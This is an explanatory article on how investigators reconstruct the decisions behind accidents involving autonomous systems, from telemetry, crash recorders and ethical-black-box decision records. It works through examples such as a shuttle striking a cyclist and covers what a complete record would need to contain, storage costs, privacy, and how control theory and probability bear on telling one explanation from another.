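# Decision records and telemetry reconstruction in the investigation of autonomous system accidents

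## What evidence does an autonomous system leave after an accident?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Driverless cars are the best-known kind, but the term also covers some spacecraft, aircraft, care robots and software agents. To work out what such a system did in an accident and why, investigators can either read whatever it recorded about its own decisions or infer those decisions from outward traces such as speed, position, video, damage and bystanders' memories.

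An investigation often starts with very little information. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a paper on the software of autonomous heavy trucks, describes fault reports that typically mention a visible symptom, such as an unexpected stop, but not what happened before it. Experienced operators offer guesses, some of them wrong. The engineers' main evidence is the recording of the run, which contains sensor signals, changes of driving state and text logs. The engineers own that recording, but an outside investigator at a road crash may have far less to work with.

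### One decision, from sensor to brake

In a hypothetical accident, a driverless shuttle is travelling along a main road at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A cyclist on a side street crosses the give-way line without stopping. The shuttle brakes too late and hits the cyclist.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design of an autonomous vehicle as a chain of modules, each working on the output of the one before. First, cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), wheel sensors and satellite positioning produce a stream of raw data, which a localisation step combines with a map to determine the vehicle's position. The data is bulky, and companies keep only some of it. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, the vehicle processes external camera data on board by default, and only two types of camera recording,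 "safety event" and "fleet learning", are eligible to be sent to the company. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* adds that there are limits on which data fields a vehicle records and for how long.

Perception turns the raw data into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a velocity. The shuttle's memory now contains an entry for a bicycle, ahead and to the right, moving at 4 metres per second. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, in this case that the cyclist will stop at the line. Planning then uses that forecast to pick a path and speed for the shuttle, which continues at 10 metres per second. A fraction of a second later the modules run again on newer data and replace all three results, which are lost unless the developer has arranged to log them.

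Control, the last stage, converts the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. This stage again leaves durable evidence, because the commands move a heavy machine. The vehicle's crash recorder stores speed and braking, tyres may mark the road, and other people's cameras may film the motion.

Evidence from outside the vehicle can substitute for records of sensing and control. A street camera can show roughly what the sensors faced, and the vehicle's motion shows what the control system did. Prediction and planning have no such substitute, because a mistaken forecast about a cyclist leaves no mark on the road, and neither does a path that the planner considered and rejected.

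The stages are less distinct in newer designs. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an end-to-end system as a neural network, trained as a whole, that takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its driving software. Such a network may hold no entry labelled "bicycle", only embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training rather than from an engineer. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that decision making in a pure end-to-end system is hard to understand. Waymo has an interest in this argument because it runs robotaxis on a rival design, but the difficulty is real.

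That rival design is a hybrid. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange embeddings but also produce explicit objects, road features, predicted behaviour of other road users and proposed trajectories, which a separate onboard layer checks. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise finds that people now use "end-to-end" for many systems that keep much of their internal structure. The architecture matters to an investigator because it limits what even a perfect recording could contain. One vehicle could record an object labelled as a cyclist and its predicted path, while another could record only numbers that somebody still has to interpret.

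### Telemetry, reconstruction, internal state and decision record

*Telemetry* means measurements of a system's outward behaviour and condition, such as speed, position, brake pressure or battery level, stored on board or sent elsewhere. The shuttle's telemetry shows that it travelled at a steady 10 metres per second until one second before impact, then braked at 5 metres per second squared and collided at 5 metres per second.

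*Reconstruction* means inferring what happened in an accident and why, from telemetry, video, physical traces, witnesses and models. Suppose a shop's camera shows the cyclist coming into open view three seconds before impact. The shuttle covered 20 metres in the two seconds before it braked and another 7.5 metres while braking, so it was 27.5 metres from the point of impact when the cyclist appeared. Stopping from 10 metres per second at that rate of braking takes 10 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), so the shuttle had ample room to stop. It began to brake 2.5 metres, or a quarter of a second, too late.

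The investigator has reached this strong finding without examining the software, but it does not explain the delay in braking. The braking would have looked the same if the cameras had not detected the cyclist until the last moment.

*Internal state* is what the system holds in memory when it decides: tracked objects, predicted paths, counters, mode and current plan. In the shuttle, it included the cyclist's correct position and a wrong forecast. A *decision record* is made at the time of a decision and preserves the inputs, the internal state, the software version and the chosen action. Every autonomous system has internal state, but it has a decision record only if its developer built one, and the record holds only what the developer chose to include. A good record of the shuttle accident would contain the cyclist's track from 2.8 seconds before impact, the forecast that the cyclist would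 stop, the plan to hold speed, and the moment when the forecast changed and braking began. It would let an investigator trace the failure to prediction rather than to the cameras.

### What a safety investigator asks, and what a court asks

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, organise a safety investigation around three questions: what happened; why it happened, and what that reveals about weaknesses in the system's design and operation; and how to prevent it from happening again. Investigators aim to learn from the accident, and they produce a set of recommendations.

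In a fictional case, Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and her assistance robot fails to raise the alarm. The investigators photograph the flat, interview Rose, her neighbour, a paramedic and the cleaner, and extract the data from the robot's ethical black box, a proposed recorder for robots that stores sensor inputs, actuator commands and internal decisions. The data show that the robot had been losing its connection to the flat's central hub on and off for 24 hours, including at the time of the fall. They contain no entry for the fall, but they do include several spoken requests from the robot for help with the connection, which Rose probably did not understand.

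To identify causes from these facts, the investigators draw a graph of what led to what. They check its links with a counterfactual test, in which they ask whether the accident would still have happened if one factor had been different. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would not have helped because it also sent its signal through the hub. Their first recommendation is therefore a backup communication channel for the robot, and a daily reminder about the bracelet is much lower on the list.

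The black box showed that the robot's sensors were giving erroneous data. Investigators learned the likely reason, weekly wiping with disinfectant under the housing complex's hygiene rules, from their interview with the cleaner. The case is invented, so it isn't evidence that the method works, but it illustrates how the method should work and why investigators may need evidence that onboard recorders don't capture.

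Unlike a safety investigator, a court that assigns liability asks who owed a duty to whom, whether they breached it, whether the breach caused the harm, and who must pay. The two can give the same fact different weight. The cyclist in the shuttle case ignored a give-way line, which might settle much of a lawsuit but matters little to the investigator, since cyclists do ignore give-way lines and the software has to handle them.

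Many legal systems separate safety investigation from assigning blame. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which governs civil aviation accident investigations, has prevention as its sole objective, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. In the United States, the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 49.831.4 Nature of investigation* defines inquiries by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties. The U.S. Code also bars the use of any part of the board's accident reports in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. Britain applies the same principle to driverless vehicles. Under *Part 3 Policing and investigation* of its Automated Vehicles Act (2024), the purpose of inspectors does not include establishing blame or liability.

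The practical reason, according to Winfield and colleagues, is that staff speak more openly when nobody can use their words to discipline them. Machine records fit this arrangement awkwardly because courts want them too. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) reports that researchers, insurers and officials have proposed a recorder for every kind of autonomous system, partly to give courts and lawyers the data trail they need to decide who is liable. A company that designs a decision record therefore knows that the record may be used as evidence against it.

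### Recorders for machines with a human operator

The recorders now in service developed from earlier aircraft recorders. In 1939, engineers at a French flight-test centre were recording altitude and speed on photographic film. In 1953, David Warren, an Australian research scientist, conceived a device that would store cockpit voices along with instrument readings. The leading aviation countries made flight recorders compulsory during the 1960s.

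Airliners still divide the work this way. The flight data recorder stores control positions, engine data and other measurements (at least 88 of them under US rules), typically for the last 17 to 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder stores sound. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) lists what investigators get from it: engine noise, warnings and switch clicks, as well as the crew's spoken intentions and their awareness of the aircraft's condition. The voice recorder is therefore the closest thing in older practice to a decision record, though it captures the crew's thinking only when they say it aloud.

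In July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus cleared to land on a runway at San Francisco lined up with a parallel taxiway instead, descended to 100 feet and passed over two aircraft on the ground before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the event was, newer sound had overwritten the cockpit voice recording. The NTSB knew where the aircraft had gone and identified several serious safety issues, but according to the FAA, investigators had no direct evidence of how the crew perceived the scene or reached their decisions. The NTSB has listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recordings were overwritten this way, and at least 14 more since. The new rule raises the minimum recording time on newly built aircraft from 2 hours to 25.

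Cars have a much smaller device, the event data recorder, which keeps a few seconds of vehicle signals around a crash and is usually inside the module that fires the airbags. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule of the US road-safety regulator, gives the recorder's main purpose as helping investigators understand speed, braking and throttle just before a crash. The 2006 standard specified five seconds of data at two readings a second. Agency research later found that five seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections or where a car leaves the road. The standard is moving to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, with a phase-in from September 2028 to September 2031 for most manufacturers. The recorder holds data in temporary memory before writing them to permanent storage, so it needs reserve power to save them if the crash cuts the supply.

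The shuttle's sampling rate was two readings a second, so the start of braking could have fallen anywhere in a half-second gap, during which the shuttle travelled 5 metres. Whether it could have stopped depended on a difference of 2.5 metres. Ten readings a second would have reduced the distance travelled between readings to 1 metre.

Recording the same signals more often does not add new ones, however. *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (2025), which used recorder data from real US crashes, lists forward speed, brake and accelerator pedal positions, and sideways acceleration. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) points out that event data recorders capture no detailed information on location, trajectory, time or context. These gaps were tolerable when a person drove, because pedal positions showed what the driver did and an investigator could ask a surviving driver why. In a driverless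 car, any pedal signal reflects a software command, and there is no driver to interview.

### Which questions each kind of evidence can answer

Telemetry and reconstruction are well suited to establishing what happened. They describe physical motion, and much of the evidence, such as the shop's camera footage, does not depend on the system under investigation. A decision record covers the same events as the system represented them. If the shuttle's record places the cyclist 20 metres away, an investigator still needs the camera footage or the road measurements to find out whether the cyclist was there.

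Decision records, however, are better than reconstruction at explaining why an accident happened. Reconstruction can rule out some explanations, for instance by showing that the shuttle had no room to stop, but it usually leaves several possible. A decision record can identify the stage at which the decision went wrong, as long as it includes that stage and describes it accurately. The record covers only the software, so investigators need documents and interviews to learn why the developer trusted such a forecast and who approved the shuttle for that road.

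Either kind of evidence can help prevent another accident, but the remedies differ. With only telemetry and video, the shuttle's operator could lower its speed wherever a side street joins the road. This would help whatever the cause was, but it would slow every trip. With the decision record, engineers could correct the forecast and then test whether the shuttle brakes in time when a cyclist ignores the line.

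## What must a decision record contain to be complete?

A decision by an autonomous system has the form of a mathematical function:

action = policy(current input, memory, parameters, configuration, random draw)

The policy is the program that turns the five items in brackets into an action. These are its only inputs, so a record of the program, the five items and the resulting action contains everything that affected the decision. Few real records are this complete. What an investigator loses depends on which item is missing, as the case of the shuttle and the cyclist shows.

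The *current input* is what the sensors delivered at that moment. Without it, nobody can tell whether the cyclist was hidden from the cameras or the perception software failed to detect the cyclist in a clear image. The list of detected objects does not help, because it contains only what the software detected.

*Memory* is whatever the system carries over from earlier moments, such as tracks, counters and the current plan. Suppose the shuttle counts successive forecasts that the cyclist will not stop, and brakes only when the count reaches three. Given the same camera image, it would brake if the count stood at two but hold its speed if the count stood at zero. Without the count, investigators cannot explain why braking began when it did. Engineers can sometimes recompute memory, since each new state follows from the previous state and the latest input. To do so, they need either every input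 since the system started or a snapshot of memory from the moment the recording begins, so five seconds of sensor data alone is not enough.

A complete decision record must identify the exact version of the neural network's *parameters*, the numbers that training sets inside it, because any software update can change them. If the operator updates its fleet after the crash and the record does not identify the old version, investigators cannot tell whether the updated vehicles still have the fault. The record can contain an exact version identifier instead of the parameters themselves, provided that somebody keeps the matching copy.

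*Configuration* covers the settings people choose, such as the map, maximum speed and braking thresholds. Without a record of it, investigators cannot tell a design fault from a setting the operator changed.

The *random draw* matters because some planners generate candidate paths partly by chance. Without a record of the draw, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the shuttle would hit the cyclist every time in that situation or once in a thousand times. The draw also matters for replay, which is running the same software again on recorded inputs.

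The record must contain both the command and the result of each action. If it contains only the measured deceleration, investigators cannot tell a late braking command from slow brakes.

All these entries must also share a clock. *Building A Multi-Sensor Platform For Autonomous Driving Research* (Marques de Araujo, Mounier and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian research vehicle with several computers, whose clocks can drift apart on long drives. The team took the time from a satellite receiver and distributed it over the vehicle's network, a method that can keep clocks within about a millisecond of each other. On the shuttle, a mismatch of a quarter of a second would shift its position by 2.5 metres relative to the cyclist's, the full distance by which it braked too late. A computer on the Canadian vehicle also crashed during a drive, which left a gap in the camera data. The team concluded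 that other researchers could hardly have made sense of the gap without a written logbook, so a good record must also include failures of the recording system.

### Complete for which question?

A decision record can be complete for one question and nearly useless for another. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) motivates its survey with the International Telecommunication Union's "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl named Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no witnesses. The police may first want to know whether the software or a remote operator was driving, which a single time-stamped flag would show. Her parents may ask whether the vehicle detected her, which requires a list of detected objects. To explain why the vehicle did not brake, engineers also need its forecast and its plan.

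Whether a record is complete depends on what somebody wants to do with it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a removal test for completeness. The paper covers decisions inside organisations, such as clearing an image for publication, and lists ten questions that a record should answer. A question belongs on the list if leaving out its answer, while keeping the other nine, prevents a reader from explaining the decision, seeing the limits of what it supports, deriving it again, or challenging it.

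The same reasoning applies to the shuttle, and it allows a record to leave some things out. Brandes accepts a record that states that nobody can derive the decision again and explains why. Noting that the shuttle did not save its random draws is better than saying nothing about them, because a reader could then assume that there were none.

*Brain API* (2026) reports a similar result for software agents. All six of its auditor's questions could be answered from a full decision record, but only two could be answered from an ordinary log of admitted and rejected requests.

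### Five levels of record

The smallest useful record consists of *mode flags*, which show whether the automated system was on and when control changed hands. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) describes test vehicles that log each handover between the software and the safety driver. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records time-stamped events of this kind. In the shuttle case, the flags would show that the software was driving but would provide no information about the cyclist. As of 2024, US rules did not require event data recorders, the ordinary crash recorders, to store even whether automation was on, according to *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024).

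*Vehicle signals* describe the machine's motion and controls. *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026) presents a readout from the memory chip of a badly damaged recorder. Five seconds before the crash, the car was travelling at 54 km/h with the accelerator released, the brake off and the wheel turned 62 degrees to the left. Later readings show the car slowing down while the driver steered. The analysts concluded that the driver's response was consistent with having noticed the danger. That inference is reasonable for a person who brakes and steers together, but the same data from a driverless car would not support it.

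*Object lists and plans* add the internal state, and at this level the shuttle's wrong forecast becomes visible.

*Rejected alternatives* show what else the planner considered. The shuttle's planner may never have generated a path with early braking, or it may have generated one and scored it badly because hard braking could injure standing passengers. These faults have different remedies, but a record of only the chosen path cannot show which one occurred. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes a design that logs the alternatives, the reason for the choice and the conditions that would have changed it. In one simulated example, a warehouse robot stops when it detects a worker 1.5 metres away. The log adds that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and carried on if its estimated collision risk had been below 0.2.

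Temel tested the design on 500 simulated decisions with injected faults, such as truncated explanations, and reports that 98.1% were reconstructable. The paper also counts 23 failures among the 500, which would make it 95.4%. To count as reconstructable, a decision needed only a log containing an action, some alternatives and a reason, whether or not the reason was true. No outside investigator tried to use the logs.

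The top level consists of *raw sensor data with the exact software build*, meaning the precise version of the program and its parameters. Only this level lets an investigator check perception against what the sensors received. For an end-to-end network that holds no explicit objects or plans, it may also be the only level above vehicle signals. Investigators still need the smaller records, because even hours of lidar scans will not show who was driving.

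### The ethical black box and its draft standard

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed the ethical black box in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They argued that all robots and autonomous systems should carry one, and that the public was unlikely to trust these machines without such transparency. The later paper on robot accidents by Winfield and colleagues applies the idea to Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. Pepper's box should store compressed images and sound, motor commands and joint positions, speech, battery level, network status, location and high-level decisions. Ideally it would keep both the sound of a spoken command and the speech recogniser's transcript, so that an investigator could tell a misheard order from a bad decision.

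Winfield began building the software with a much simpler record. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) gives his first data structure, for a small wheeled robot called the e-puck. The structure holds the robot's identity, two motor values, eight infrared readings, the battery level and a number for the current decision. A developer could add a reason for the decision, such as avoiding an obstacle on the right. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so that recording cannot disturb the robot's behaviour.

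*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard. The standard defines one record identifying the robot, its maker and a responsible person, another giving the number and dates of the stored entries, and a long series of robot data records. When storage is full, the newest entry overwrites the oldest. The draft covers some parts of the decision function much better than others.

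| Part of the decision | What the draft standard provides |
|---|---|
| Current input | Optional fields for touch, infrared, motion and temperature sensors, sound clips, camera frames and user commands |
| Memory | No dedicated field |
| Parameters and configuration | An optional robot version number, but no dedicated field for the software build |
| Random draw | No dedicated field |
| Action | Optional fields for the commanded and actual position of each motor, the robot's replies, and a decision code with a reason |

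The only compulsory contents of a robot data record are its size, date and time, the robot's own clock reading and a checksum (a short code that reveals accidental corruption). A robot could therefore comply while storing nothing about its sensors or decisions. Manufacturers could fill the gaps by defining extra fields.

The decision field holds a four-digit code and a text string for the reason, which may be empty. In the draft's worked example, the code is 0020 and the reason is "obstacle detected". Two of the eight infrared sensors read 0.23 and 0.15 while the other six read 0.05, so an investigator can compare the stated reason with the sensor readings. The draft leaves the meaning of each code to the manufacturer or operator, and an investigator without that code list could not interpret the code.

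The suggested sampling rates suit slow indoor robots: motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds, camera images every 10 seconds, and user commands as they happen. But the shuttle covers 20 metres in 2 seconds, twice its stopping distance.

The draft also lists a benefit that conflicts with its design, as a footnote acknowledges. A robot could use the box to answer a user who asks why it just did something, but its control system would then have to read from the box, so data would no longer flow only one way. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes the draft as incomplete because it specifies only the data and their format, and invites comments towards later versions.

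### What each level costs to store

The usual objection to fuller records is that they need too much storage, and arithmetic shows when that objection is valid. A stream's data rate in bytes per second is the number of items times the bytes per item times the readings per second. The table applies this formula to ten hours of driving. The figures for the first four levels are illustrative assumptions about a vehicle like the shuttle, and those for raw data come from published sensor rates.

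| Level | Assumption | Rate | Ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode flags | One 20-byte event a minute | Under 1 byte/s | 12 kB |
| Vehicle signals | 100 signals of 4 bytes, 100 times a second | 40 kB/s | 1.4 GB |
| Object lists | 200 objects of 200 bytes, 10 times a second | 400 kB/s | 14 GB |
| Rejected alternatives | 50 paths of 1,000 bytes, 10 times a second | 500 kB/s | 18 GB |
| Raw data, one camera | Full HD, uncompressed, 30 images a second | 187 MB/s | 6.7 TB |
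| Raw data, four lidars | 1 gigabit a second each | 500 MB/s | 18 TB |

The camera figure uses the example in *AdaptAV* (2026), an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with three bytes per pixel. The lidar rate comes from *Been There, Scanned That* (Khalid, Maurya and colleagues, 2025), which gives a somewhat higher ten-hour total of 22 terabytes for four units. The paper estimates that cloud storage for one vehicle's lidar data would cost more than $10,000 a month and that uploading a single day's data over a fast wireless link would take nearly 40 hours.

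Published data rates for whole vehicles vary widely. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a commonly accepted figure of about 10 gigabytes a minute, or 167 megabytes a second, while *Behavior Forests* (2024) cites up to 40 gigabytes a second, about 240 times as much. Such totals mean little without a list of the sensors and the compression used.

Storage needs jump only when the record includes raw data. Everything else adds up to less than one megabyte a second, or about 34 gigabytes in ten hours, which fits on a cheap memory card. Cost is therefore a poor reason not to record a vehicle's forecasts and plans.

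Such records are harder to store for a whole fleet. Temel estimates that a warehouse robot making ten decisions a second would record 2 to 5 kilobytes for each, or at most 4.2 gigabytes a day. Six months of records from 100,000 robots would exceed 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes). Temel projects that compression could reduce this to 2 to 5 petabytes, but has not tested it at that scale.

Compression can also shrink raw data. *OASIS* (2026), a system that adjusts video compression while the vehicle drives, cut the data sixfold on average while reducing the accuracy of perception tasks by less than 1.5%. Khalid and colleagues shrank lidar data from repeatedly driven streets by a factor of 210. Their method compares each scan with an earlier one from the same place and stores mainly the differences. The rebuilt scan can be off by up to 15 centimetres, which would rarely matter for measuring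 a road but might change what perception software detects at the edge of its range. Rebuilding also requires the earlier scan, so if the operator deletes or alters it, nobody can properly reconstruct the scene of the accident.

### Recorders that choose what to keep

Another way to save space is to use triggers that keep only the interesting moments. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) distinguishes triggers by what sets them off. A rule-based trigger fires when a signal crosses a threshold, as in an event data recorder, and may miss a collision too gentle to jolt the vehicle. A semantic trigger fires on recognised content, such as a cyclist in the road, so it fails when the perception system doesn't recognise the cyclist. An error-based trigger fires when observed behaviour differs from expected behaviour, which helps only if the expectation was right.

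Much of this work aims to collect training data, where missing an event does little harm. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) keeps segments that the vehicle classifies as novel, uncertain or critical. *Behavior Forests* discards behaviour that is not dynamic or is already known to be irrelevant. An investigator may need the kind of segment that these methods discard. The shuttle, for example, held a steady speed during the seconds when it should have been slowing down.

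*The Smart Black Box* (Yao and Atkins, 2019) describes an event recorder for cars with an explicit selection rule. The recorder classifies each frame (the sensor data from one instant) as normal driving, a cut-in by another car, hard braking, a conflict (a cut-in that leaves dangerously little room) or a crash. For most classes, the value rises with rarity and equals −log₂(p), where p is the class's probability, rescaled so that a crash scores 1. Normal driving scores 0.009, hard braking 0.37 and a conflict 0.72. A cut-in instead scores higher the closer the other car is.

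For each frame, the recorder picks a compression quality d between 0 and 1 that balances size against value. In the simpler version of the method, it minimises

(compressed size at quality d) − w × value × d

where w sets how much value counts against storage. When the disk fills up, the recorder deletes the stretches of driving with the lowest value, with a small bonus for recent ones.

Yao and Atkins tested this on about three hours of simulated motorway traffic and compared it with a simple recorder that deletes the oldest data. With 500 megabytes of storage, the Smart Black Box kept all 541 conflict frames and the simple recorder kept 113. But the Smart Black Box kept slightly fewer of the 5,865 hard-braking frames than the simple recorder did (1,599 compared with 1,719), because its rule ranked hard braking below some of the cut-ins. The test also assumed that the recorder detected every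 event correctly, which no real detector does.

The simpler version of the method protects the run-up to an event by giving nearby frames a higher value, which follows a bell curve about one second wide. In the shuttle accident, the shuttle braked hard enough to count as an event, starting one second before impact, but its wrong forecast appeared 1.8 seconds before the braking began. The formula gives those earlier frames a value of 0.37 × e^(−1.8²), or about 0.015. This is close to the 0.009 given to normal driving, so the recorder would compress the decisive frames almost as heavily as frames of an empty road.

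Heavy compression measurably reduces what anyone can learn from the images later. Yao and Atkins ran an object detector on the stored images and scored its agreement with the results on the originals, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.74 to 0.80 on the event frames and 0.47 on the normal frames. Uniform compression at medium quality would have given 0.68 on the normal frames. An investigator who wanted to know whether the cyclist was detectable would be working with the normal frames, which are the worst images in the file.

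A simple safeguard is for a vehicle to hold a fixed window of recent data, such as the last ten seconds, and save all of it when something happens. This is feasible because ten seconds of uncompressed data from four lidars takes 5 gigabytes, but it still depends on the vehicle detecting the event. Temel's storage plan keeps full detail for 24 hours, and after that keeps it only for decisions the system has flagged, with summaries of the rest. In the fictional case of Rose, the robot never detected her fall, so nothing would have prompted it to flag a decision. Unless someone had asked for the data within a day, only summaries would have remained.

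### Privacy

A record detailed enough to explain an accident also contains data about people nearby, and nearly all the people recorded will never be in an accident. Omeiza and colleagues point out that tracking an autonomous vehicle reveals where its passenger is and which routes they often take, and when. Veitas and Delaere (2018), in *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles*, studied a recorder meant to recover the exact situation around an event. They warn that such devices collect huge amounts of data, at least some of it highly sensitive and subject to privacy law.

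Privacy exposure grows unevenly from level to level. Mode flags reveal little about anyone. Vehicle signals can show how a person drives, and a 2015 US act already allows researchers to download crash recorder data only if they do not disclose personal information or the vehicle's identification number. Object lists describe a pedestrian as a moving box with a position and a speed, whereas raw video can show a face or a number plate. The object list is therefore a good trade-off for privacy, as it is for storage, but the investigator has to trust that the perception system labelled the scene correctly.

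Privacy matters more when the robot is in a home. The black box in Rose's case held 24 hours of data on the whereabouts of Rose and anyone else in her flat, and the draft standard has fields for sound clips and camera images. Overwriting old entries gives residents some protection, since nobody can play back a conversation from last month. It also means investigators can lose evidence they don't retrieve in time, as happened with the cockpit recording from San Francisco. Keeping data for longer would help after an accident that nobody notices at first, but it would also store more of the private lives of households that have no accidents.

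## Why can one telemetry trace fit several different decisions?

Without a decision record, an investigator has to infer what the software decided from what the machine did. This often fails because different internal states can produce the same motion.

Suppose a delivery robot has a counter like the shuttle's, except that it counts detections. The robot's camera takes ten images a second. The count goes up by one each time the software detects an obstacle in an image and resets to zero each time it doesn't. The robot brakes only when the count reaches ten, so that a stray reflection cannot stop it. Two robots can have the same speed and position even though one, with a count of 9, may be a tenth of a second from braking and the other, with a count of 0, is at least a second away.

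This robot is not *observable*, a term from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with controlling machines through measurement and feedback. A system is observable if different internal states always lead to different outputs, so anyone who has the outputs can work out the state. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the concept around 1960.

### How much the inputs matter

Investigators can sometimes infer the robot's earlier count from what it does next. If an obstacle appears and the software detects it in every image from then on, the robot brakes after one image if its counter started at 9 and after ten if it started at 0, so they can work out the starting count from the delay. But if the software detects nothing in the next image, the counter resets to zero whatever its value was, and they can't recover the earlier count from anything that happens later.

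For this robot, ten detections in a row are what control theorists call a universal input. Such an input separates every pair of states that any input could separate, as *Exponential stabilizability and observability at the target imply semiglobal exponential stabilizability* (2024) explains. The mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that universal inputs always exist for systems with sufficiently smooth equations.

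Machines that jump between separate states, as most software does, may have no universal input. For example, in 1956 Edward Moore constructed a small machine in which some test can tell any two given states apart, but no single test can identify the starting state. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* attributes this to each test changing the machine's state, which destroys the evidence another test would need. An engineer with several copies of the machine in the same starting state could run a different test on each, but accident investigators have only one run, with inputs that nobody chose.

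Investigators often do not know those inputs either. *Nonlinear Unknown Input Observability* (2017) treats two states as indistinguishable when suitable unknown inputs would give both the same output. Suppose the delivery robot hits a bicycle, and its telemetry shows a constant speed for the last two seconds, or 20 images. The software may have detected nothing in any of them, or it may have twice detected the bicycle in nine images and missed it in the tenth, so that the counter reset each time when it was one detection short of braking. The motion is the same in both cases, but the repairs are different. A detector that missed the bicycle in every image needs replacing, whereas one that missed it only occasionally may need only a counting rule that tolerates a missed image.

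### Finding a fault without finding the whole state

Investigators rarely need to know a system's entire internal state. They usually want to know whether it passed through a faulty state, which can be easier to determine. In *Observability and diagnosability of finite state systems*, De Santis and Di Benedetto (2016) distinguish observability from *diagnosability*, the possibility of determining from the outputs that a particular state has occurred.

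One of their examples is a machine with six states that displays only the letters a, b and c. The goal is to detect state 3, but states 1, 3 and 5 all display a, so a single a doesn't show which of them the machine is in. State 3 always comes between two b's, while state 1 leads to a c and state 5 follows a c. The sequence b, a, b therefore proves that the machine was in state 3 one step earlier. A recording that starts one step later contains only a, b, which fits state 5 equally well.

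In another of the paper's examples, the machine can take either of two routes, and both display a, a, a, c. One route passes through a critical state at its second step and the other at its third, so an observer can be certain that a critical state occurred but can't tell at which step. The timing could matter in an accident, because a fault that began before the cyclist appeared may have a different cause from one that the cyclist's appearance triggered.

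### A collision with three explanations

Probabilities can show how much a given piece of evidence narrows the field. Suppose that a bicycle rolls into the delivery robot's path and the robot hits it without braking. Investigators consider three explanations:

- The software did not detect the bicycle.
- It detected the bicycle but predicted that it would stay still.
- It detected the bicycle and predicted its movement correctly, but a rule such as the ten-detection counter suppressed the braking. (The Uber test car in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, had a suppression rule of its own.)

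The investigators give each explanation a *prior*, the probability they assign to it before they examine the evidence. They then estimate each explanation's *likelihood*, the probability of finding this evidence if that explanation is true. The telemetry shows constant speed up to the impact. Either of the first two faults would nearly always produce that, so each gets a likelihood of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 allows for the robot slowing down for some unrelated reason. Suppressed braking gets 0.8, because the counter might have reached ten just before the impact.

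Bayes' rule says to multiply each prior by its likelihood and divide by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The total is 0.88. Dividing by it gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.18, which are barely different from the priors.

Suppose the robot also logged the bicycle as "tracked, predicted static". The probability of this entry is 0.01 if the software never detected the bicycle, 0.95 if the prediction was at fault, and 0.02 if the software predicted the bicycle's movement correctly. The investigators multiply these by the probabilities they calculated from the telemetry, which gives 0.0051, 0.2915 and 0.0036. Dividing each product by their total, 0.3002, gives the last column of the table.

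| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of telemetry | After telemetry | Likelihood of log entry | After log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not detected | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Predicted to stay still | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Braking suppressed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Information theory measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, with the formula

H = −Σ p log₂ p

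where p runs over the probabilities of the explanations. The result is zero when one explanation is certain and 1.58 bits when all three are equally probable. The investigators start with 1.485 bits. The telemetry reduces this to 1.465, a gain of about a fiftieth of a bit, and the log entry reduces it to 0.22.

The priors and likelihoods in the table are assumptions, and only the two "after" columns are calculated. The calculation also assumes that the telemetry and the log entry are independent given the explanation. But the pattern does not depend much on the exact figures. The telemetry barely changes the probabilities because its likelihoods are nearly equal across the explanations, so they almost cancel out when the investigators divide by the total.

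Telemetry therefore also cannot settle a disagreement between investigators. Suppose a second investigator distrusts the counter and starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The same telemetry changes these only to 0.21, 0.32 and 0.47, so this investigator still considers suppression the most probable explanation, while the first still favours a failure to detect. After the log entry, both assign the prediction fault a probability of at least 0.96.

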